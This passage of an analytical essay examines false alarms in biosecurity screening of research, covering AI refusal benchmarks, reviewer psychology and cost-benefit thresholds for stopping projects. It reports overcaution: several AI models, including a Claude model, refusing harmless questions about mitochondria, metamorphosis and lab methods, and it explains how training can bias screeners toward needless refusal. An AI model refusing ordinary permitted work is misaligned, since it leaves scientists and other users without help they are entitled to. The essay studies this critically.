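Other papers from the summer of 2026 give a mixed picture. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It concludes that companies can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more elsewhere. In signal detection terms, that means separating high-risk requests from the rest more accurately, not just lowering the threshold for refusal. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it, and found significant refusal rates on routine research tasks. It attributes these refusals to safeguards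 that respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology. The companies' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction of the runs reached the stage the test was designed to measure.

The two results may not conflict. *BioTIER* used questions, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* gave models research tasks to carry out, and a task may contain more of the words that set off a filter.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports the lowest rate. Its screener checks research plans and is the closest of these systems to the one in the running example. The screener refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, the rate in the running example. Even that limit is optimistic, because the plans were made from templates by swapping the gene location, inserted material and cell type, so they were not 288 independent cases.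 The developers also found and fixed two ways that unusual phrasing caused false refusals outside the test set.

Scientists have complained about the strictest safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the next day. In July, users posted screenshots of the model refusing questions about mitochondria and about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) includes a screenshot from a physician who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. According to the model's notice, the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

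The best-documented complaint is *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a post on a researcher's blog (bede.im, 2026). The blogger and a molecular biologist asked several models how a laboratory method selectively breaks open human cells in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did all four open-weight (publicly downloadable) models they tried. The molecular biologist scored the two best answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%. The blogger also describes a week in which Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

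These reports show that false alarms happen on very ordinary questions, and that updates can bring them back. They can't show how often false alarms happen, because people post screenshots of refusals but rarely of answers. The blog's comparison used only one question.

### The test of Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose and rank research hypotheses, checks each research goal for safety before starting work. To test this check, the developers used language models to help write 1,200 dangerous goals across 40 topics. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) reports that the system rejected all of them.

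If real dangerous goals resembled the 1,200 test goals, the check would miss fewer than about 1 in 400. But the paper reports no matching test on harmless goals, and a system that rejected everything would also have scored perfectly. The co-scientist does accept some goals, since the paper describes it suggesting drugs for leukaemia and working on how genes spread between bacteria, but these projects are too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 10%. The developers also did not publish the 1,200 goals, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

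### Funding proposals and peer review

Two studies with no connection to hazards measured error rates more fully, because their authors had something to check the screener against.

In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) studied 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India, of which a committee had already chosen 323 as suitable for expert review. To predict those choices from each proposal's objectives, they compared a language model with a word-frequency method that in practice relied on hand-picked lists of keywords.

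| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable proposals found | 255 of 323 | 148 of 323 |
| Unsuitable proposals let through | 115 of 636 | 96 of 636 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 78.95% | 45.82% |
| False-positive rate | 18% | 15% |
| Precision | 68.92% | 60.66% |

The language model was a little stricter, but that explains only part of the gap. If the scores are normally distributed, the keyword method separated the two groups by about 1.7 standard deviations and the language model by only 0.9. Changing the model's threshold would not have removed this difference in separation.

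The results from Nagarajappa and colleagues are too weak a basis for concluding that keywords beat language models at screening. The researchers did not set out to compare particular models, and they added fixed rules that made the language model exclude any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. They also describe no separate test set, so whoever chose the keywords may have fitted them to the same proposals the study scored. The committee was judging whether a proposal suited a call for policy research, and a few words may be a good guide to that.

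Still, these error rates come from real proposals, and they are much worse than the running example's. A screener with the keyword method's error rates would catch about 8 of the 10 catastrophic plans and raise about 18,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in 2,300 would be correct. In the funding programme, the same error rates gave a precision of 69% because a third of the proposals were suitable.

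In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI systems that look for mistakes in scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave the systems clean copies. The best system found 81% of the planted errors in the machine-learning papers. Two small models trained specifically on peer reviews found less than 3% in either field.

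The study defines a system's "false-positive rate" as the share of its flags on clean copies that are clearly false, whereas the term would ordinarily mean the share of clean papers that the system flags. By the study's definition, the rate is below 10% for most of the systems. One system, Skepthical, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only about three of them (2.8%) were clearly false. Most of the others presumably pointed to real mistakes, since a "clean" copy lacks only the planted ones. Read as an ordinary false-positive rate, the 2.8% would suggest that Skepthical flags almost no clean papers.

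The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. When GPT-5.5 got more detailed instructions for the machine-learning papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13%. The rate also varied with the kind of flag. In the machine-learning papers, the study counted 67% of the leading systems' flags about mathematics as false. No human checked these verdicts. Computer algebra and Python code tested the flags about mathematics and numbers, other language models judged the rest, and flags with an ambiguous verdict did not count as false.

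### What each study could measure

Only two of the studies report enough data to calculate sensitivity, false-positive rate and precision on real items. One covers screening for controlled DNA and the other screening for proposals that suited a funding call.

| Study | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, preprints | No | No, only a ceiling of about 11% on discarded preprints | No |
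| Baum and colleagues, DNA orders | Yes, no misses among controlled sequences | Yes, about 0.02% | Yes, about 93% of refusals |
| Weidener and colleagues, AI models | Yes, on 15 requests | Yes, on 47 harmless requests | No, the mix of requests was artificial |
| *BioTIER*, AI models | Yes, on test questions | Yes, on test questions | No |
| *BioSecBench-Refusal*, AI models | Yes, on test tasks | Yes, on routine tasks | No |
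| *BioFirewall*, research plans | Not in the test of legitimate plans | Yes, none of 288, on templated plans | No |
| Google's co-scientist, research goals | Yes, on 1,200 invented goals | No | No |
| Nagarajappa and colleagues, funding proposals | Yes, 46% and 79% | Yes, 15% and 18% | Yes, 61% and 69% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, errors in papers | Yes, on planted errors | No, despite the name | Roughly, on clean copies |

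## What false alarms do to reviewers

A screener's error rates describe only the first stage. Reviewers still have to read the 1,009 plans that the screener in the running example flags each year, about four every working day, and work out which nine are catastrophic.

### The hours

If an expert needs three hours to read each flagged plan, look up earlier work and ask the scientists questions, the 1,009 flags take about 3,030 hours a year, or a little under two people working full time. Reviewers spend all but 27 of those hours on harmless plans. They work about 336 hours for each catastrophic plan in the queue, roughly ten weeks for one person.

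The three hours per flagged plan are an assumption, and the workload rises or falls in proportion to them. At one hour per plan, a part-time reviewer could handle the work. If all five members of a committee spent three hours on every flagged plan, the total would be about 15,000 hours, or between eight and nine full-time jobs.

Nearly all flags are false alarms, so the workload grows with the number of plans screened, by about 3,000 hours for every extra 100,000 plans. With a million plans a year, the operator would need about 17 reviewers, or a screener with a tenth of the false-positive rate. In *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening* (2022), an online discussion of a proposal to vet preprints, one participant warned that the person-hours could be expensive, and another replied that this sounded like an engineering problem. Better engineering could reduce the number of flagged files, but experts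 would still have to read the rest.

AI systems could very quickly increase the number of plans to screen, though how much depends on what counts as a plan. In a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next batch. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates over six rounds. Each reaction was a different recipe for making the same fluorescent protein without living cells. The table shows how much work this project would create for reviewers at a false-positive rate of 1%.

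| What counts as one plan | Plans | Expected false alarms | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Each round | 6 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| Each plate | 580 | 5.8 | 17 |
| Each reaction | 36,000 | 360 | 1,080 |

It would be silly to review each of the 36,000 recipes for one protein separately. The average of 360 is misleading, because a screener that wrongly flagged one recipe would probably flag thousands of others like it. But a single review at the start would miss the later recipes, which GPT-5 chose after seeing the earlier results. Reviewing each round seems a reasonable compromise.

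The project's software checked every design before the robots ran it, but only for whether they could physically carry it out. People were still closely involved. OpenAI says the work needed human oversight to improve protocols and handle reagents, and *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) cautions against giving AI all the credit for the result. A reviewer with doubts about a recipe could therefore have asked the scientists involved.

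### Attention over time

Review hours are less useful if reviewers become less accurate as they work. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem at the request of the Royal Air Force and published his best-known results in 1948. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

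Mackworth's result is a poor guide to reviewing research plans. A double step lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening is different, because the image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A research plan also stays in place, and a reviewer who reads two or three a day can take a break at any time.

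People can still look straight at something without taking it in. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering when targets were rare. A reviewer's mind could easily wander in the same way while reading their fortieth vaccine protocol of the month.

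### Rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, a bit like the contents of a suitcase in an X-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. The tools were no harder to see, but people gave up sooner when they didn't expect to find one.

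Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same 14 radiologists later read all 100 images in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

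In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful than in the clinic.

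The effect may be worse for each particular kind of hazard. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the running example, the nine catastrophic plans make up about 0.9% of all flagged plans. If they were spread evenly over the seven categories in the US policy, each category would make up about 0.13%.

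In signal detection terms, reviewers have their own threshold, which rises when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed more evidence to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Being a professional made no reliable difference either. The size of the shift is less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1 in 100.

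This gives an operator a reason not to lower the screener's threshold too far. In the earlier signal detection example, the lowest threshold catches about one more catastrophic plan a year than the middle one, but only one in 1,000 of the plans it flags is catastrophic. If reviewers missed 30% of the catastrophic plans flagged at the middle threshold and more than 36% of those flagged at the lowest, they would find fewer at the lowest threshold despite reading ten times as much.

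However, the experiment closest to research review suggests the opposite. It is one of seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). Participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. Partway through, the researchers made unethical proposals rarer for some participants, who then began to reject ambiguous proposals they would have let through earlier. Reviewers who behaved like this would miss fewer hazards but confirm more false alarms.

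Feedback probably explains much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who were told after each decision whether they were right became more reluctant to report a rare target. In sorting tasks without feedback, people broadened their idea of the target instead. Research reviewers seldom find out about their misses, so their situation is more like the one in the ethics-board study. But they do get some feedback from talking with the scientists, which often shows that a worrying plan is harmless. After a few hundred such conversations, a reviewer may start to expect that result.

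I would therefore be wrong to treat the 30% miss rate as a prediction for research review.

The ethics-board study differs from hazard review in that its participants saw unethical proposals become rarer during the session, whereas a hazard reviewer sees few hazardous proposals from the first day. The evidence for the wider effect is also mixed. In a comment on a replication request at FORRT, an open-science organisation, a researcher reported reproducing the results of the first study, which used coloured dots, but said that a student's online attempt had failed.

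### When most alarms are false

Reviewers also learn how far to trust a flag. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might interact with another drug or trigger an allergic reaction, and many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these systems and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts.

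An override can be correct, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. But someone who dismisses dozens of useless warnings a day will eventually dismiss a useful one just as quickly.

In laboratory experiments, many people respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved right, a habit called probability matching. A reviewer who did this in the running example, where one flag in 112 is right, would properly investigate about nine files a year.

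Research reviewers are unlikely to dismiss flags as readily as doctors dismiss drug alerts. A drug alert interrupts a doctor's other work, and the doctor can dismiss it with one click. Checking flags is a research reviewer's job, and they may have to give written reasons for clearing a plan. They are more likely to read the plans less carefully. There is about a 41% chance that the first hundred flags will all be false, and by then reviewers may be spending twenty minutes on each plan instead of three hours.

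### Trusting the machine too much

People can also rely too much on a machine, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simple flight simulator. Students who watched the gauges without help responded to about 97% of the important events. Others had a usually reliable computer aid, and they responded to only about 59% of the important events it failed to announce. Some also followed the aid's advice when the gauges plainly contradicted it.

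This is consistent with the drug alerts, because the same reviewer could easily make both mistakes. When hazards are rare, reviewers learn that flags are nearly always wrong and clearances are nearly always right, so they could come to ignore flags and accept every clearance without question.

Automation bias can affect how reviewers read flagged plans as well as cleared ones. If reviewers see a score with each file, they may skim a catastrophic plan that only just reached the threshold. If a language model's written explanation describes the wrong danger, they might check for that danger, find nothing and stop reading.

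### What gets through both stages

A catastrophic plan is only caught if the screener flags it and the reviewer then recognises it. The sensitivity of the whole process is therefore:

overall sensitivity = screener's sensitivity × reviewer's sensitivity on flagged hazards

If reviewers miss 30% of the hazards in the queue, the running example's overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The screener catches 9 of the 10 catastrophic plans, and the reviewers recognise an average of 6.3 of those 9. A perfect screener would raise this only to 7, while perfect reviewers would raise it to 9. An operator in this position would gain more by helping the reviewers than by buying a better screener.

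The second number has to come from hazards the screener flagged. These may be the more obvious ones, in which case reviewers would do better on them than on hazards in general.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. In the clinic, radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study called 20% of the planted healthy images abnormal. Research reviewers with the same error rates would confirm 6.3 catastrophic plans and about 200 harmless ones, so about 3% of the plans they confirmed would be catastrophic. That is higher than the 0.9% before review, but still far too low to treat a confirmed flag as proof.

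### From mammograms to research plans

All these numbers come from tasks that take much less time than reviewing a research plan. The radiologists in the laboratory session read 100 cases in about three hours, or less than two minutes each, while the running example allows three hours for one plan.

Some misses in fast tasks are simple slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who had pressed "no target" too quickly often caught the mistake when allowed to correct their last answer. A reviewer who writes a report over an afternoon has plenty of chances to do the same. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe earlier experiments in which forcing searchers to wait before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture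 they had not yet looked at.

Researchers who study the effect separate two decisions: when to stop looking, and how much evidence is enough to call something a target. The first probably matters less in document review, though a reviewer may still skip an appendix. The second seems more likely to apply. A reviewer may read the dangerous step carefully, remember the last hundred plans that looked worrying but turned out to be fine, and decide that this one is fine too.

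Experts also disagree about which research is dangerous, a problem that is mostly absent in mammography, where a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer. Because of this disagreement, reviewers might miss more than 30% of catastrophic plans even if rarity had no effect on their judgment.

### Planted cases

Airports deal with rare targets by adding fake ones. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor staff, and screeners who fall below a set standard have to retrain.

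Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 test trials, which always contained a T and were followed by feedback. In those sessions, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

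The benefit did not extend far beyond the planted target. When students had to look for either a T or an O, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the test trials. Eye tracking suggested that the tests drew their attention to shapes like the planted ones. So planting test cases based on mousepox and bird flu in a research screening queue could make reviewers better at spotting those hazards but do little to help them spot one nobody has thought of.

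Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% for airport baggage screeners. Planted images clearly don't guarantee good screening, although screeners might do worse without them.

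Planting enough cases would also take time. To raise the share of hazards in the running example's queue from 0.9% to 10%, the operator would need about 102 fake plans, which would add around 300 hours of reading. Reaching 50% would take about 990 fake plans and would nearly double the workload.

Planting even a smaller number of hazards would help the operator measure reviewers' sensitivity. If reviewers found 70 of 100 planted hazards, their true sensitivity on plans of that kind would probably be between 60% and 79%. The operator can't get this estimate from real cases. The operator would also need a way to intercept a planted case that a reviewer had confirmed as a hazard before it triggered an official investigation. In the mammogram study, radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report.

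### Feedback, second readers and ranked queues

Feedback might help reviewers, but the wrong kind could make them miss more hazards. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target". Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was there. Telling reviewers each time they correctly clear a plan could therefore make them more willing to clear the next one. Some experimenters have reversed the shift by exaggerating how many targets people missed, but in one mammography task this made people too ready to report cancer. Accurate feedback on planted hazards seems safer.

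A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If either could confirm a flag and each independently missed 30% of hazards, both would miss only 9%, so they would catch 8.2 of the nine flagged catastrophic plans instead of 6.3. If each also wrongly confirmed 20% of harmless plans, they would confirm 360 false alarms instead of 200. Real reviewers share training and assumptions, so the gain would probably be smaller. Becker and colleagues report that experiments with two searchers have had mixed results.

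The operator could also have reviewers read the highest-scoring plans first. In the earlier signal detection example, the top 15 or so plans include 4.6 of the nine catastrophic ones on average, so a reviewer who started there would find hazards often. The other 994 plans would contain 4.4, or about one in 226, and reviewers who knew they were reading the bottom of the list might take those plans less seriously. Mixing high- and low-scoring plans and hiding the scores would avoid that, but the most dangerous plans might then wait for months.

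Reviewers could instead compare plans with each other. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people picked the item that looked most like the target rather than saying whether a target was present, and the prevalence effect disappeared. The effect came back when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was the target. Choosing the most worrying of ten plans might therefore help reviewers decide which to read first, but someone would still have to decide whether that plan was dangerous.

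The case for shorter shifts is the weakest here. Mackworth found that breaks and shorter working periods helped people watching his clock, but a research reviewer's boredom builds up over months. Rotating people between hazard review and other work might help more, though these experiments did not test that.

### AI reviewers

A language model that reads each plan in a new session has no memory of earlier plans, so it won't tire or learn from experience that most flags are false. This protection is weaker if the operator gives the model many plans in one long conversation, where earlier plans may affect its later judgments, or states in the prompt that hazards are extremely rare. The model could also read the whole queue in a day.

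The larger problem is that an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the screener. Suppose a second model with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate reviews the 1,009 flags. If its errors are independent of the screener's, it will confirm about eight of the nine catastrophic plans and only about 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones. If it makes exactly the same errors, it will confirm all 1,009, so the review will remove no false alarms. Real models would fall between these two cases and probably share many errors, as in the literature-sorting tests.

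Copies of one model also lack the variety of a group of people. Every cancer that the radiologists missed in the clinic was found by at least one colleague in the laboratory. If one copy of a model misses a hazard because of a gap in its training, the other copies will probably miss it too, and a scientist who found wording that fooled one copy could use it again.

Planted cases are easier to use with AI reviewers, since a model can read thousands of them without taking up experts' time. The operator could plant the same cases for the screener, the AI reviewer and the human experts, and count how many hazards all three miss.

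## When a missed hazard costs more than a false alarm

With the error rates in the last example, reviewers would confirm about 6 catastrophic plans and 200 harmless ones, so an agency that stopped every confirmed plan would be wrong about 97% of the time. Stopping them all might still be right if letting one catastrophic plan go ahead is far worse than stopping a harmless one.

### The cost rule

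Let *p* be the probability that a plan is catastrophic. Stopping the plan is a mistake only if it is harmless, and letting it go ahead is a mistake only if it is catastrophic. Call the cost of the first mistake C_FP, for false positive, and the cost of the second C_FN, for false negative. On average, stopping costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP and going ahead costs *p* × C_FN. Stopping is cheaper when *p* × C_FN is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

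*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed hazard and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for stopping a project is a 50% probability that it is hazardous. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so an operator who can't quantify how bad either mistake is can still set the threshold by deciding how many wrongly stopped projects would be as bad as one miss.

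A flagged plan in the running example has odds of 1 to 111 of being catastrophic. Stopping every flagged project is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 111 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a project. If reviewers read the plans first and the agency stops only those they confirm, a miss needs to do only more than about 32 times as much harm.

"Pays" here means that stopping all flagged plans is better than stopping none, but stopping only some of them is usually better still. In the signal detection example, a plan that only just reaches the middle threshold has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being catastrophic, far below the average for flagged plans. Suppose a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms. Stopping nothing is then as bad as wrongly stopping 2,000 projects, and stopping all 1,009 flagged plans is as bad as wrongly stopping 1,200. Stopping only the 200 or so highest-scoring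 plans, each of which has at least a 1 in 201 chance of being catastrophic, is as bad as wrongly stopping about 670.

The rule also assumes that stopping a plan removes the danger. The US government's 2026 policy bans only federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so a scientist with private money or a laboratory abroad could carry on. If stopping a project removed only half of the risk, the ratio in the running example would have to be 222 instead of 111.

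### What goes into the two costs

Research counts as catastrophic if it carries a serious chance of disaster, so the expected harm from missing it is that chance multiplied by the harm the disaster would do. For example, if a plan has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, missing it leads to 100,000 deaths on average.

The harm from a false alarm is harder to see. Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, according to Treatment Action Group. Suppose that a harmless tuberculosis project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a treatment that cuts those deaths by a tenth, and that stopping the project delays the treatment by a year. The false alarm then causes 130 deaths on average. A miss is about 770 times as bad as a false alarm, so the agency should stop any plan with more than about a 1 in 770 chance of being catastrophic. It should therefore stop the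 average flagged plan, which has a 1 in 112 chance, but not the borderline one, which has a 1 in 1,500 chance.

If the project had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the treatment, the ratio would be only 77, and even the average flagged plan should go ahead. So the answer depends on a guess about the benefits of basic research that hardly anyone could defend to within a factor of ten.

In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, Imperiale and Casadevall support weighing risks against benefits but warn that nobody can assign values to either with confidence. A basic finding may have no obvious use for many years, and a laboratory's accident record may not reflect the safety improvements it made after each accident. Some calculations have suggested that a serious accident is likely in the near future, while others have put the chance near zero. Imperiale and Casadevall think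 the exercise is valuable mainly because it makes people discuss the numbers, which may lead to safer experiments.

False alarms occasionally come to light. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* left out a botulinum sequence, and later work showed that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* calls withholding the sequence responsible given what people feared at the time, but points out that without it other scientists could not check the finding or begin work on countermeasures. If the toxin had resisted existing antitoxins, withholding the sequence would have delayed the development of new ones.

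Usually nobody finds out whether stopping a line of research was a mistake. In 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, NIH's director said the agency had funded such studies partly to assess which emerging infections could cause a pandemic. The pause ended in December 2017, and two years later a coronavirus pandemic began. The paused experiments might have helped the world prepare, made no difference, or added to the danger, and there is no way to tell which.

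Stopping projects can also do harm beyond the projects themselves. Surveys suggest that scientists in training may avoid research on dangerous viruses because of the ongoing controversy over it, which would leave fewer experts for the next outbreak.

### Caution and conservatism bias

An agency that thinks a miss is 770 times as bad as a false alarm should stop a plan with a 1% chance of being catastrophic, and it can openly admit that the plan is probably harmless. Using a low threshold for this reason is not conservatism bias, which means rating hazards higher than the evidence warrants, or acting on weaker evidence than the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies.

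The severity of a hazard and its probability are easy to confuse because raising the estimate of either can lead an agency to stop a plan. Suppose an agency treats a missed hazard as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so it stops plans with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being catastrophic. A flagged plan with a 1 in 112 chance should go ahead. But the reviewer, thinking of what a pandemic would do, feels that 1 in 112 sounds complacent and multiplies the odds by ten. This raises the estimate to about 8%, so the agency stops the plan.

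This reviewer has counted the severity of a pandemic twice. The agency accounted for it when it set the ratio at 50, and the reviewer added it again by inflating the probability. Multiplying the odds by ten has the same effect as raising the ratio to 500, so the reviewer has overruled the agency's policy, probably without either of them noticing.

The distortion grows when several stages of review each raise the estimate to be on the safe side. If the scientist, the institution's committee and the funding agency each triple the odds, the odds rise 27-fold, and a plan with a 1 in 112 chance of being catastrophic reaches the final decision with an estimated probability of about 20%. Each has made only a modest allowance, and none can see the total effect unless everyone also passes on the original estimate.

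Inflated estimates do further damage because other people use them. A scientist choosing between two experiments, or a ministry with different views about acceptable risk, can apply their own threshold to an uninflated estimate of 1 in 112. They can do little with that estimate once someone has raised it to 8% for fear of missing a hazard.

Psychologists also use "conservatism" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean changing one's mind too little in response to evidence. In experiments in the 1960s, Ward Edwards asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 30% red. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags and gets 8 red ones. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is about 97%, but people typically said somewhere between 70% and 80%. A reviewer who was conservative in Edwards's sense would treat a flag as weaker evidence than it is. If the reviewer multiplied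 the odds by only 10 when the flag warranted multiplying them by 90, they would put the chance that the plan is hazardous at about 1 in 1,000, which is too low.

### Why people lean towards stopping

A reviewer who clears a project that later starts an outbreak will have to explain that decision in public. But if a stopped project would have led to a vaccine, the reviewer and the people who would have received it will almost certainly never know.

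Drug regulators have faced this imbalance for decades. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held more hearings than he could count to criticise the agency for approving drugs, but none that he could find to criticise it for failing to approve one. Critics have argued ever since that the FDA must therefore be too cautious.

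Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tested that claim for 25 deadly diseases. Drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. For each disease, they calculated the figure that would minimise the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones, using US data on the burden of the disease to estimate that harm. The best figure was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and between 1% and 2% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly. The standard rule was thus far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

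So blame does not prove bias in every decision, and a single threshold for all diseases leads to both kinds of mistake. Research screening could go wrong in the same way if it treats stopping a tuberculosis project as no greater a loss than stopping a minor curiosity. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* comes close to a remedy by proposing to accept more risk when the scientific question matters more. It supports allowing a gain-of-function experiment, in safe conditions, to find out whether a particular wild virus could spread among mammals, but argues that there is no medical need to give HIV a new way to spread. This proposal is hard to apply because, while Isakov and his colleagues could look up how many people die of pancreatic cancer, nobody has comparable figures for pandemics that research would have caused.

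Under the US government's 2026 policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function research that arises unexpectedly can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The scientist's institution can face consequences too. According to Mondaq, false statements could also lead to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. A scientist who reports a harmless project faces extra paperwork and delay. It is therefore sensible for a scientist running a laboratory to report anything doubtful, whether or not that is best for society.

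Developers can build the same bias toward false alarms into an automated screener. If raters penalize a language model more for one dangerous answer than for many needless refusals during training, it will learn to refuse in doubtful cases. Tests that contain only dangerous requests, like the one for Google's co-scientist, also encourage this, and some models do refuse most harmless requests. A screener trained this way may report inflated probabilities, and an operator who then applies a low threshold to them is adjusting twice for the harm of a missed hazard. Telling the model in its prompt to "err on the side of caution" could have the same effect.

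Scientists want to do their experiments and agencies want to fund good science, which creates pressure the other way. The magazine Reason (2025) complains that the earlier federal review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, and that funding agencies such as NIH still decided which experiments went to the panel. The first complaint overstates the case, since the official record lists changes or refusals for all four projects. The second is fair, because an agency that decides which of its own projects deserve tougher scrutiny has a reason to choose few.

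### The smoke detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls justified over-reaction the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because they want one that never misses a fire. Nesse argues that natural selection set fear, pain, vomiting and other defences in much the same way, so most panic happens when there is no real danger and can be a sign that the system is working properly.

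The cost rule also applies to an animal that hears a noise in the grass. Suppose that running away uses 100 calories, and that staying put when the noise is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 100,000. Running is the better choice whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000, so an animal that follows the rule exactly will often run from noises that are only wind.

This is a good reason to use a screener that is wrong 111 times out of 112, as long as a flag leads only to an hour or two of reading. It does little to justify cancelling the research, because the principle depends on false alarms doing little harm. The principle also concerns only how to respond to a flag, not whether to believe it, just as someone can leave a building when the alarm rings without thinking that it is on fire.

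### If a miss costs nearly everything

As C_FN grows, the threshold falls towards zero. Plans that the running example's screener has cleared still have about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being catastrophic. If a miss were more than 99,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would stop all 100,000 projects, including the cleared ones.

The rule can stop all of the life sciences even without strange numbers. If the chance of disaster is still 1% and a false alarm still causes 130 deaths, but the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, a miss causes 80 million deaths on average, about 615,000 times as many as a false alarm.

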